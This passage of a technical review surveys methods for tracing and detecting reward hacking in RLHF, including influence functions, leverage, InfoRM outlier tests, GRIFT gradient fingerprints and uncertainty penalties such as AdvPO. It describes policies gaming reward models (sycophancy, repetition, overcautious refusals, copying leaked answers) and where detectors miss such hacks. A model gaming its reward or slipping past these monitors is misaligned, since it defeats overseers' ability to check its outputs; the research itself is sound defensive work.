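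Another option, random projection, compresses each gradient to m random combinations of its entries and does the whole calculation in m dimensions. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) shows that the usual justification, that random projections preserve distances, does not cover matrix inversion. Without damping, m must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which in a large network is typically close to the number of training examples, but with damping m needs to grow only with the effective dimension.

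Hu and colleagues also identify an error that matters for policy samples, which they call leakage. The part of a sample's gradient outside the span of the training gradients contributes nothing to the true influence, but after projection it overlaps with the training gradients by chance. Leakage shrinks as 1/√m, but their bound on it grows as the damping gets smaller. An extrapolated score could therefore come with a list of apparently influential comparisons when none of them had any influence.

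### Finding biased labels

The most detailed test of influence functions on reward models used them to find bad training labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in a separate experiment 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They then computed each comparison's influence on the loss over a validation set chosen to expose the bias. The length experiment used 2,629 validation pairs in which the better response was short, and the sycophancy experiment used 171 in which the better response was helpful without flattering the user.

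Flagging comparisons that raised the validation loss detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and two measures of the reward model's confidence reached about 0.6. The distances may have done poorly because flipping a label changes neither response. At the same false positive rate, influence also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did when asked which response was more helpful.

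Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect comparisons mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random 100, 13 were mislabelled. Influence is therefore useful for choosing labels to review, but deleting all the flagged labels would also discard many correct ones.

The results depended on the validation set. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but taking them from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.620. People also have to suspect a bias before they can build a validation set that exposes it, and policies often find exploits that nobody anticipated.

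To speed up the computation, Min and colleagues used DataInf and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours.

Their other experiment used influence to guide an inexperienced labeller. Two simulated labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob, rated responses using the same four scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs for training and Alice labelled 432 for validation. Influence identified which of Bob's labels helped or harmed the reward model's performance on Alice's pairs, and a classifier used this to adjust his weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Real labellers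 would probably also disagree about the four scores themselves, and might not change their habits so readily.

### Pruning harmful comparisons

A more direct use of influence functions is to delete the comparisons with the most harmful influence. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried this on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the TL;DR dataset. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with LoRA and used conjugate gradients to estimate each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs. Removing the most harmful 10% and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.5%.

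With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points, and the gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant. The reward model also had to judge summaries without seeing the original posts, which were removed to save computation. Each conjugate gradient step used a new batch of 20 comparisons, although the method assumes the matrix stays the same throughout.

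Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared influence with gradient similarity, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. Gradient similarity was about as good as random deletion at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Deleting the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting the 30% that influence ranked as most helpful left it at about 56%. They speculate that curvature matters more around harmful examples, but errors in the solver could also explain the difference.

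### Tracing the scores of policy samples

Both of these studies audit the training data. To investigate reward hacking, one would instead start with a suspicious policy sample and look for the training comparisons that influenced its score. No published study appears to have done this for individual responses known to exploit a reward model.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) comes closest to answering this question. It studied a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 100,000 HH comparisons, and used DataInf to estimate how each comparison affected the reward model's preference between a language model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The outputs came from benchmarks for toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. Because the method combined all the gradients for a benchmark before computing influence, it ranks comparisons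 by their effect on the whole benchmark and cannot explain the score of any one response. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju checked examples against their own intuition, but did not retrain the reward model without the comparisons they identified.

Other work attributes the policy's behaviour to its training episodes. *RL-IF* (2026) estimates how an episode affects later updates and the data the policy then collects. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses gradient similarity to filter episodes, while *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients to detect reward hacking. Tracing behaviour to episodes can show when a policy learned an exploit, but not why the reward model scored the exploit highly.

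### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of deleting examples and continuing training. In a tiny network for classifying irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. In a separate test, widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. They could compute the exact Hessian for these networks, so approximating it was not the main cause of the low correlations.

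Accuracy also depended on the test point. For one network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.28 for an image with the median loss. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But the retraining was noisy. Two more passes through the complete training set changed one image's loss by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one training image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined this evidence in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and, according to Hong and colleagues, attributed part of the mismatch to the design of the evaluation.

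Bae and colleagues argue that influence estimates answer a different question from the one that retraining answers. They divide the discrepancy into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from the one near the current parameters.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the current parameters.
- Training usually stops early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
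- The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver is inexact.

The first three account for most of the discrepancy, so Bae and colleagues define another target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the parameters would move if we raised the loss on one example while penalizing changes to the parameters and to the model's other predictions. In a small network trained on digits, influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. Each comparison used only 20 deleted examples, so the low correlations are imprecise, but the contrast is large.

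This partly resolves the dispute. The PBRF is a reasonable target for finding which comparisons support a score in the current reward model, but not for finding whether the model would have learned the exploit without a certain comparison, because a retrained model could settle on quite different features. For a head trained on fixed embeddings with a penalty, the loss has a single minimum, so the two questions have nearly the same answer. In Bae and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, all five parts of the discrepancy were small.

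Randomness in training also limits what influence functions can reveal about a score. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) summarizes Bayesian work which concludes that attributions should be trusted only when they are consistent across training runs. Reward models from different pretraining runs differ in which response they score highest, so they may well also differ in which comparisons influence their scores.

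### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. They then tested whether each method could identify the harmful training examples when given a harmful output. When half of the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first at least 82% of the time. When 8% was harmful, their success rates for Llama-2 fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, while comparing hidden representations succeeded 97.7% of the time.

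Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Hessian of a large model has such low rank that its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This holds in directions without data, but the training gradients lie mostly along eigenvectors with a large eigenvalue a, where the inverse is 1/(a + λ), far from 1/λ. They also observe that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, despite very different effects on behaviour. This is compatible with influence functions, which multiply the parameter change by the gradient of the output and so depend on the direction of the change as well as its length. Influence functions still did poorly at retrieving harmful examples in the paper's experiments, though a harmful example is not necessarily the one whose removal would change the output most.

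In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a test to address this last problem. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained again without the sentences that their filters matched to a given grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so they knew that removing the sentences had an effect. Then they checked whether influence estimates for the full model identified those sentences.

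Sentences containing the target pattern ranked higher on average, but the top-ranked sentences often lacked it. At best, the pattern appeared in 86% of the top ten for sentences such as "There are few cars", 30% for reflexive pronouns and 35% for facts. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity the weakest. For facts, two-thirds of K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two relevant names. These sentences may still have helped the model learn, but citing them as the source of the fact would be misleading.

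For two of the four grammatical patterns, the method worked well only when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the influence on an incorrect version of the same sentence. In a reward model, subtracting the influence on a reference response's score likewise removes influences that raise both responses' scores equally.

Min and colleagues averaged over at least 50 validation pairs, which cancels some of the error, while Li, Zhao and colleagues started from one output at a time. This may explain why DataInf worked for Min and colleagues but not for Li, Zhao and colleagues. Auditing a single policy sample is closer to the single-output case, which is harder. Grouping samples that appear to share an exploit, and adding up each comparison's influence on all of them, should make the ranking more reliable. For a head on frozen embeddings, developers can then refit without the top-ranked comparisons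 and check directly whether the scores fall.

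## Do high-leverage responses turn out to be reward hacking?

Influence functions can help explain a suspicious score, but someone has to find the suspicious response first. A policy can generate close to 100,000 responses during optimization, far too many for people to read. Leverage could be used to screen them automatically, but a high-leverage response has a poorly determined score, which can still be correct. Only experiments can show how often such a response is hacked, meaning that it owes its high reward to an error in the reward model. The experiments below suggest that leverage can be used to detect when a training run is going wrong, but the evidence that it can identify individual hacked responses is much weaker.

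### Leverage over a training run

Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty measure behind AdvPO in the kind of set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced, where a large "gold" reward model replaces human annotators. Their gold models had 13 billion parameters, while the proxy reward models and the policies had 7 billion. They ran the experiment separately on HH dialogues and TL;DR summaries, using half of each dataset to train the proxy and the other half to optimize the policy. They labelled each comparison by sampling from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. The proxies' accuracy on validation pairs was 69% for HH and 76% for TL;DR.

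They optimized each policy for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to make overoptimization as severe as possible. Every ten steps they saved the policy's responses and computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M sums over both embeddings in every pair separately. Here they didn't subtract a reference response, so the measure includes uncertainty about the level that all responses to a prompt share. On both datasets, uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened.

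Zhang and colleagues also compared this measure with the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the single proxy. The ensemble's disagreement followed the gap less closely, and on TL;DR it didn't rise steadily with the gap. Using five small models instead of three didn't help. They suspect that models of this size are too weak to learn the preferences well. If so, the comparison shows the advantage of one larger reward model over several small ones, but it doesn't establish whether leverage measures uncertainty better than disagreement between models of equal quality.

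On HH, the uncertainty from Gaussian processes tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards about as well as leverage did. On TL;DR, it rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards were still close together, while leverage did not. Zhang and colleagues treated this as a point against Gaussian processes and mainly used leverage from then on. That choice is sensible, but because it relied partly on the TL;DR curves, those curves are weaker evidence for leverage than a fresh dataset would be. The early rise also may not have been a false alarm, since an average gap near zero can hide errors of opposite sign in individual responses, and uncertainty can reasonably increase before the policy finds an error to exploit.

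### What the averages can hide

Each point on these curves summarizes many responses from one training step. Logging every ten steps gives about 150 points per run, but neighbouring points are far from independent because the policy changes little in ten steps. The gap rises during training, so anything else that rises steadily will correlate with it, including the step number and the KL divergence from the SFT model. The experiment therefore shows that leverage increases along with overoptimization, but not that it adds any information to these simpler signals.

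A correlation over training steps also doesn't show that leverage can detect individual hacked responses. Suppose the share of hacked responses rises from 0 to 30% during a run, while drift in the policy's style doubles the leverage of every response, hacked or not. If both changes are linear, average leverage and the share of hacked responses have a correlation of exactly 1. Yet at any given step, leverage is no better than chance at telling hacked responses from the rest.

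The gap can reflect a difference in scale between the two reward models as well as error. Label flipping makes this worse. When the gold model scores one response 3 points above another, it prefers that response with a probability of 95%. After 30% of the labels are flipped, the probability in the training data is only 68%, and a proxy that fits this perfectly gives the response a lead of 0.76 points. Without rescaling, the gap is more than 2 points even though the proxy has learned everything it could from the labels.

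### Outliers in an information bottleneck

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* examined individual responses in 2025, using a reward model called InfoRM. An ordinary embedding can retain a lot about a text that has nothing to do with its quality. InfoRM forces the information through a bottleneck. An encoder turns each response into a Gaussian distribution over a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the score from a random draw. Training maximizes

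log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − β(KL⁺ + KL⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and each KL term measures how far a response's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. An entry with mean m and standard deviation s adds ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²) to its KL term.

An entry with no information about the response has m = 0 and s = 1 and adds nothing to the penalty. One with m = 2 and s = 0.1 adds 3.8 before multiplying by β. If both responses in a pair have such an entry, the penalty at β = 0.1, the setting that worked best in the paper's tests, is 0.76, which is more than the 0.69 that the model can gain by going from a coin-flip prediction to certainty. Training therefore pushes InfoRM to drop features that don't help predict annotators' choices and to store the others only coarsely.

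The detector then works as follows:

1. Collect the vectors of many responses from the SFT model, and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. For each policy sample, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D² from μ, using Σ as the covariance.
3. If the SFT vectors are Gaussian with k entries, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Use this to find the probability that an SFT response would be at least as far away.
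4. Flag the sample if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of policy samples that the test flags. The paper uses it to measure how severe reward hacking has become.

The experiments covered four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) and fifteen datasets. GPT-4 judged which responses were hacked, using instructions that listed severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. In every setting, the plots show hacked responses at much larger distances than SFT responses or normal responses from the policy. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the groups in the one setting where the paper compared them, so the covariance matters.

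The GPT-4 labels narrow this result because they count only repetition, refusals and digressions as hacking. These noticeably change the form of a response, so they should be easy to detect by distance. A fluent answer with an invented citation would count as normal even if the reward model overrated it. GPT-4's instructions also don't mention the reward, so it could label a bad response as hacked even if the reward model gave it a low score.

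The 1% threshold also depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. With 128 entries, D² has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16, and the 1% cut-off is about 168. A typical SFT response therefore has a D of 11.3, and the cut-off is 13.0. If the policy's responses spread just 15% more widely than SFT responses in every direction, the test would flag about half of them even if none were hacked. To bring the vectors closer to a Gaussian, the method keeps only those within a high-probability ellipsoid. It also applies a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more. These steps may well improve detection, but they could also shift the actual false-alarm rate away from 1%.

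In some of these runs, the policy was trained on an ordinary reward model, and InfoRM was used only for monitoring. The policy therefore had no incentive to avoid responses that were unusual by InfoRM's measure. Leverage is usually computed from the same reward model that the policy is exploiting, which makes detection harder.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The paper also looked for the same pattern in an ordinary reward model's features and didn't find it. Responses were more scattered there, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who used ordinary features successfully. But the two studies measured different things:

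| | Zhang and colleagues | *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Responses in the preference comparisons | Responses from the SFT model |
| Sign of failure | Gap between proxy and gold reward | GPT-4 finds repetition, overcaution or digression |
| Unit of analysis | Training step | Individual response |
| Evidence on ordinary features | Uncertainty plotted against the gap | A visualization of where responses lie |

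The whole discrepancy could come from whether leverage is averaged over batches or measured for single responses. If hacking raises a response's leverage by half of the standard deviation among normal responses, leverage separates single hacked responses from normal ones with an AUC of only 0.64. The average of 64 responses has a standard error of one-eighth of a standard deviation, so the average for 64 hacked responses would be four standard errors above the normal mean. The same features would then give a clear curve over training, even though individual outliers would be a poor guide to hacking.

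The reference set matters too. An appendix to InfoRM argues that the SFT covariance is proportional to the differenced sum, which would make InfoRM's distance nearly the same as leverage for comparisons. The argument assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws with mean zero, but they answer the same prompt, so their embeddings share information about it. Let B be the covariance of the average embedding across prompts and W the covariance of responses around their prompt's average. The SFT responses then have covariance B + W, and the differences within pairs have covariance 2W. These are proportional only if B is zero or proportional to W.

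For example, suppose a feature has a variance of 99 between prompts and 1 among responses to the same prompt. A policy sample 10 units from the usual answer to its prompt is ten standard deviations away by the second measure, but only one standard deviation away relative to all SFT responses. Variation between prompts hides the change, as it hid the switch from English to French in the bilingual example.

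This may explain why outliers could be informative in InfoRM but not in an ordinary reward model. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in comparisons, so the bottleneck should remove most of them, which would shrink B and leave mainly the variation that matters for comparisons. The paper attributes the difference to the removal of irrelevant information in general and doesn't single out variation between prompts. An easy test would be to subtract each prompt's average SFT embedding from the ordinary features and recompute the distances. If hacked responses then became outliers, the problem would have been the choice of covariance rather than the features.

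The negative result also comes from a visualization, which may not preserve distances in thousands of dimensions. The result is a good reason to doubt that unusual embeddings are usually hacks, but it doesn't directly test leverage computed from differences.

### Uncertainty on fixed comparisons

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates on individual comparisons, without a policy. One of its four methods, the Bayesian linear head, uses the square root of leverage. The other three measure disagreement between 20 small networks on top of a shared embedding, between eight LoRA versions of the model, or between 20 runs with different parts of the final embedding switched off at random. It trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and evaluated them on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences.

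Each method gives every response an interval of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. Although the Bayesian linear head usually ranked highest, the ensemble of small networks beat it when the study trained both on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets.

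A high ranking score doesn't necessarily mean that the uncertainty identifies errors, because part of the score reflects accuracy. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right. If it is confident in 600 of the correct predictions and 60 of the incorrect ones, it scores 0.55. If it reports no uncertainty, every prediction counts as confident and it still scores 0.40. The score mixes accuracy and uncertainty by design, but the study also describes a version that removes this effect by setting both 0.2s to zero, which gives the model without uncertainty a score of zero.

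The interval widths were also a choice, with half a standard deviation on either side for the Bayesian linear head and two for the small-network ensemble and the switched-off embeddings. If taken literally, a Gaussian interval of half a standard deviation on either side contains the true value only 38% of the time, so the estimates are better read as a ranking of responses than as probabilities.

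The larger limitation for reward hacking is that the RewardBench responses were not selected for high scores on the model under test, whereas optimization selects policy samples for high scores. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the complications of training. Its results show that leverage is a competitive measure of uncertainty on ordinary comparisons, which is necessary but not sufficient for detecting hacks.

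### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* measures how well reward hacking can be detected in individual responses, but its rewards come from programs that check the answers rather than from a learned reward model. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised, for instance, as a problem ID. In a multiple-choice logic task, the policy could earn the reward by guessing.

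The method, called GRIFT, computes the gradient of the log-probability that the policy assigns to its own reasoning on a problem. To save computation, it uses only small LoRA adapters in five layers. It compresses each gradient by random projection and scales it to length 1. A clustering algorithm then divides the compressed gradients into two groups, and an inspector reads the 16 examples closest to each centre to decide which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, the inspector was a strong language model.

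For mathematics and code, the study identified hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. A response counted as hacked if the policy's answer was right with the correct hint and wrong with the wrong one. This is better evidence than a judge's opinion because it tests whether the answer depended on the hint. For the logic task, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

The study reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of hacks that the method finds). GRIFT reached about 80% on both the code and logic tasks. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the policy can give the answer reached about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning reached about 10% on code and 40% on logic. F1 depends on how common hacking is, so flagging every response scores 67% when half of them are hacked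 and 95% when nine in ten are. GRIFT's F1 fell once more than 90% of responses were hacked, because its clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

GRIFT uses gradients, as leverage for a whole network does, but it scales each one to length 1, which discards the size that leverage depends on. Leverage also compares a response with the reward model's training data, whereas GRIFT compares the policy's responses with each other and has no Gram matrix. GRIFT therefore needs enough hacked responses to form a cluster, while leverage could in principle flag the first one. But GRIFT can find hacks that involve no extrapolation, such as copying a leaked answer that the checker correctly accepts.

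On the mathematics task, clustering the policy's hidden states from the same layers was less accurate than GRIFT at most training steps, and so was a linear classifier trained on those states with labels. The result doesn't carry over directly to last-layer leverage, which uses a reward model's embedding instead of the policy's hidden states. But it suggests that gradients can contain useful information that a single layer's activations lack.

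### How many flags would be right?

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when hacking is rare. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are hacked, and a leverage cut-off flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 responses, it would flag 40 of the 50 hacked ones and about 48 of the 950 normal ones, so only about 46% of the flagged responses would be hacked.

That may be good enough for choosing responses to review, since nearly half of the flagged responses would be hacks, compared with one in twenty responses picked at random. It is less satisfactory for automatic penalties. Zhang and colleagues trained with batches of 64, so a run of 1,500 steps produces about 96,000 responses. At the same rates, the detector would correctly flag 3,840 hacks and wrongly flag 4,560 other responses.

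Precision depends heavily on how common hacking is. If half of all responses are hacked, 94% of the flags are right, but if one in 200 is hacked, only 7% are. The false-alarm rate can also rise during training. Developers would probably set the cut-off so that it flags 5% of held-out responses from the SFT model. As the policy learns, even its good responses become less like those of the SFT model, and more of them will exceed the cut-off. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20% while 5% of responses are still hacked, only 17% of the flags are right.

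The same arithmetic applies to MOP. Suppose the test flags 10% of a policy's responses and detects 80% of hacks. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, about 11% of the responses are hacked, but if the rate is 10%, none are. A rising MOP is a reason to look at the responses, but we can't use it to estimate the share that are hacked without knowing the false-alarm rate on the current policy's normal responses.

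### Comparing responses with equal proxy reward

A more decisive test would have to separate leverage from the proxy reward, since a high proxy reward is already a warning sign of hacking. If true reward differences and errors are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, then on average half of any lead in proxy reward is error. Leverage is likely to be high for the same responses, because doubling the difference u between a policy sample and its reference doubles the predicted lead in a linear model and quadruples the leverage. Leverage could therefore appear to detect hacking only because it is correlated with the proxy reward.

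The remedy is to compare responses from the same training step with the same proxy lead over their reference responses, and check whether those with higher leverage have lower gold reward. Suppose the head is fitted without a penalty, true leads have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error for a response with leverage h has variance h. For responses with a proxy lead of r, the expected true lead is then r/(1 + h) by regression theory. With a proxy lead of 2 points, the expected true lead is 1.8 points at h = 0.1, 1 point at h = 1 and 0.4 points at h = 4. If gold reward did not decline in this way, leverage would not be measuring the errors that separate proxy reward from gold reward.

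The test should compute leverage from differences between embeddings and compare it with the separate sum, the Mahalanobis distance from SFT responses, and simple baselines such as response length and the change in log-probability from the SFT model. If leverage can't beat response length, it isn't worth much as a detector, even if it follows the gap closely over a run.

People, or a trusted gold model, would need to label low-leverage responses as well as high-leverage ones, because labelling only the flagged responses would reveal false alarms but not missed hacks. The number of labels needed is manageable. If 5% of responses are hacks, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 100 hacks, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the hacks are independent, but a policy that finds one trick that earns high reward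 tends to repeat it. If all 100 hacks use the same trick, they provide little more evidence than one hack would, so the test would need several training runs in which the policies find different exploits.

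## Does penalising leverage during optimization reduce reward hacking?

Developers can subtract an uncertainty penalty from every score during optimization instead of sorting responses into suspect and acceptable ones. A good response penalised by mistake then loses some reward but isn't rejected. In experiments so far, policies trained with such penalties have usually outperformed policies trained without them, but the size of the gain varies greatly between models, and part of it comes from other changes to the training.

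### Penalizing the standard error or the variance

Let r now be a policy sample's predicted lead over its reference response, and h the leverage of the difference between their embeddings. Two natural penalized rewards are

r − γ√h and r − γh,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. √h is the standard error of the lead, and h is its variance. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for linear rewards grows with √h, which is an argument for penalizing √h.

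The two penalties behave differently as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose it moves t units in a fixed direction of the embedding space, and each unit adds a points to the predicted lead and s points to its standard error. Then r = at and h = s²t², so

- r − γ√h = (a − γs)t
- r − γh = at − γs²t².

With the √h penalty, the penalised reward is a straight line in t. If γ is below a/s, it rises however far the policy moves, and if γ is above a/s, it falls as soon as the policy moves. Penalising the standard deviation of a reward ensemble with linear heads on a shared embedding also gives a straight line, because that standard deviation, like √h, grows in proportion to t. With the h penalty, the penalised reward rises to a peak at t = a/(2γs²) and then falls.

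The feature that annotators preferred 99 times out of 100 has a weight of 4.6 and a standard error of 1. With a √h penalty of γ = 2, the policy gains 2.6 points for every extra unit of this feature, however far it has already moved. With an h penalty of γ = 0.5, it stops gaining at 4.6 units. The feature that only one comparison supported has a weight of 1.63 and a standard error of 2.06. The same √h penalty makes any movement along it a loss, while the h penalty allows about 0.4 units. The √h penalty therefore mainly determines which directions are worth pursuing, and the h penalty limits how far the policy goes in each.

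If the true reward is linear, a policy should keep pursuing a well-supported feature, and the √h penalty correctly allows this. The h penalty is safer if the benefit levels off, as in the answer-length example of Gao and colleagues. However, where it stops the policy depends on how precisely the data determine the weight, not on where the benefit ends. With a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind, s² is a hundred times smaller, so the policy can go a hundred times further before the h penalty stops it. Most language models normalize the last hidden layer, so t can't grow without limit. If γ is small, both penalties may fail to stop the policy within the range it can reach.

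### Linking the penalty to the KL coefficient

Hahami and colleagues derive a value for γ. Suppose the reward for a response is uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution p that has mean μ and variance σ². Imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays τ · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The adversary's best choice is to keep the variance and lower the mean by σ²/τ. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2τ²), so the adversary pays σ²/(2τ), and the total is

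μ − σ²/τ + σ²/(2τ) = μ − σ²/(2τ).

If σ² is the leverage h, the penalty σ²/(2τ) is the h penalty with γ = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β, the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so the uncertainty penalty adds no coefficient to tune. At τ = 0.05, a standard error of 0.2 points lowers a response's reward by 0.4 points. Lowering τ to give the policy more freedom also makes the uncertainty penalty larger.

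For distributions that aren't Gaussian, the adversary's result is −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]. This formula includes the usual ways of combining an ensemble's scores, since it approaches their mean as τ grows and the lowest score as τ shrinks to zero. Between these extremes, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean only approximates the formula, and the error can be large. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 5 points and the other two give it 1. The mean is 4.2 and the variance is 2.56. At τ = 0.25, the exact formula gives 1.4, but the variance penalty gives −0.9, which is lower than any member's score.

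Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is about 71%. Leverage does not have this sampling noise, but it depends on the regularizer λ and the embedding.

Uncertainty lowers the reward in this derivation because Hahami and colleagues chose to guard against bad cases. Their Bayesian version, which has no adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2τ), so uncertainty raises the reward. They acknowledge that the KL coefficient and the adversary's penalty coefficient play different roles, and that they set the two equal for simplicity. The paper has no experiments, so whether 1/(2τ) is a good setting for a language model remains to be tested.

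### One worst case for the whole policy

These penalties treat every response separately. AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead looks for the single set of head weights that would be worst for the policy as a whole. Its objective is

max over π, min over w: E[wᵀφ(x,y)] − E[wᵀφ(x,y_ref)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where y comes from the policy π, y_ref is a reference response, and w must satisfy (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b². M is the sum over the individual training embeddings, so it has the weakness that the bilingual example exposed.

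The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average reference embedding. The KL term doesn't involve w, so the task is to make wᵀg as small as possible within the ellipsoid. The minimum lies on the surface, in the direction −M⁻¹g from the centre:

w = ŵ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Multiplying by g gives the worst-case value, ŵᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). This is a √h penalty on the average embedding, as in the pessimistic policy of Zhu and colleagues. During training, each response receives the adjusted reward

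r(x,y) − b · φ(x,y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

and the reference response receives the same adjustment.

AdvPO penalizes the average embedding difference, not each response separately. For example, let M be the identity matrix and b = 1, and suppose the policy produces two kinds of response equally often, whose embeddings differ from the reference by (3,1) and (−3,1). The average difference is (0,1), so AdvPO's penalty is 1. Penalizing each response separately gives an average penalty of √10, or about 3.16. By the triangle inequality, the penalty on the average difference cannot exceed the average of the separate penalties if both use the same b. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic in this sense.

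The smaller penalty is justified if the reward is linear and only the average matters. If the first weight is too high, the reward model overrates the (3,1) responses and underrates the (−3,1) responses by the same amount, so the average score is still right. But a user who receives a (3,1) response still gets an overrated answer, and the errors don't cancel if the reward isn't linear. Suppose the first feature is length, and the policy makes half its answers far too long and the other half far too short. The reward model may overrate both, but the average length is normal, so AdvPO applies no penalty for length.

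The adjustment can even raise the reward of an uncertain response. If 60% of the responses are at (3, 1) and 40% are at (−3, 1), the average moves to (0.6, 1). Each response at (3, 1) then loses 2.4 points and each response at (−3, 1) gains 0.7, although they all have the same leverage. AdvPO penalises movement in the direction the policy as a whole is drifting, so a response that differs from the references at right angles to that drift is not penalised.

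### Did AdvPO produce better policies?

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO in the gold-model set-up they had used for their uncertainty measure. The gold reward rose and then fell on both HH and TL;DR with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. It stayed high with AdvPO, and the policy remained much closer to the SFT model. The uncertainty of the AdvPO policy's responses also stayed level, but this is weak evidence against hacking because AdvPO's objective directly penalizes uncertainty.

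They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the real human labels and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the method named first. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | HH | TL;DR |
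|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties v. PPO | 33.5 – 27.0 | 50 – 30 |
| Separate penalties v. ensemble penalty | 39.5 – 31.0 | 64 – 26 |
| AdvPO v. PPO | 31.0 – 20.0 | 75 – 18 |
| AdvPO v. PPO with references | 35.5 – 25.0 | 55 – 39 |
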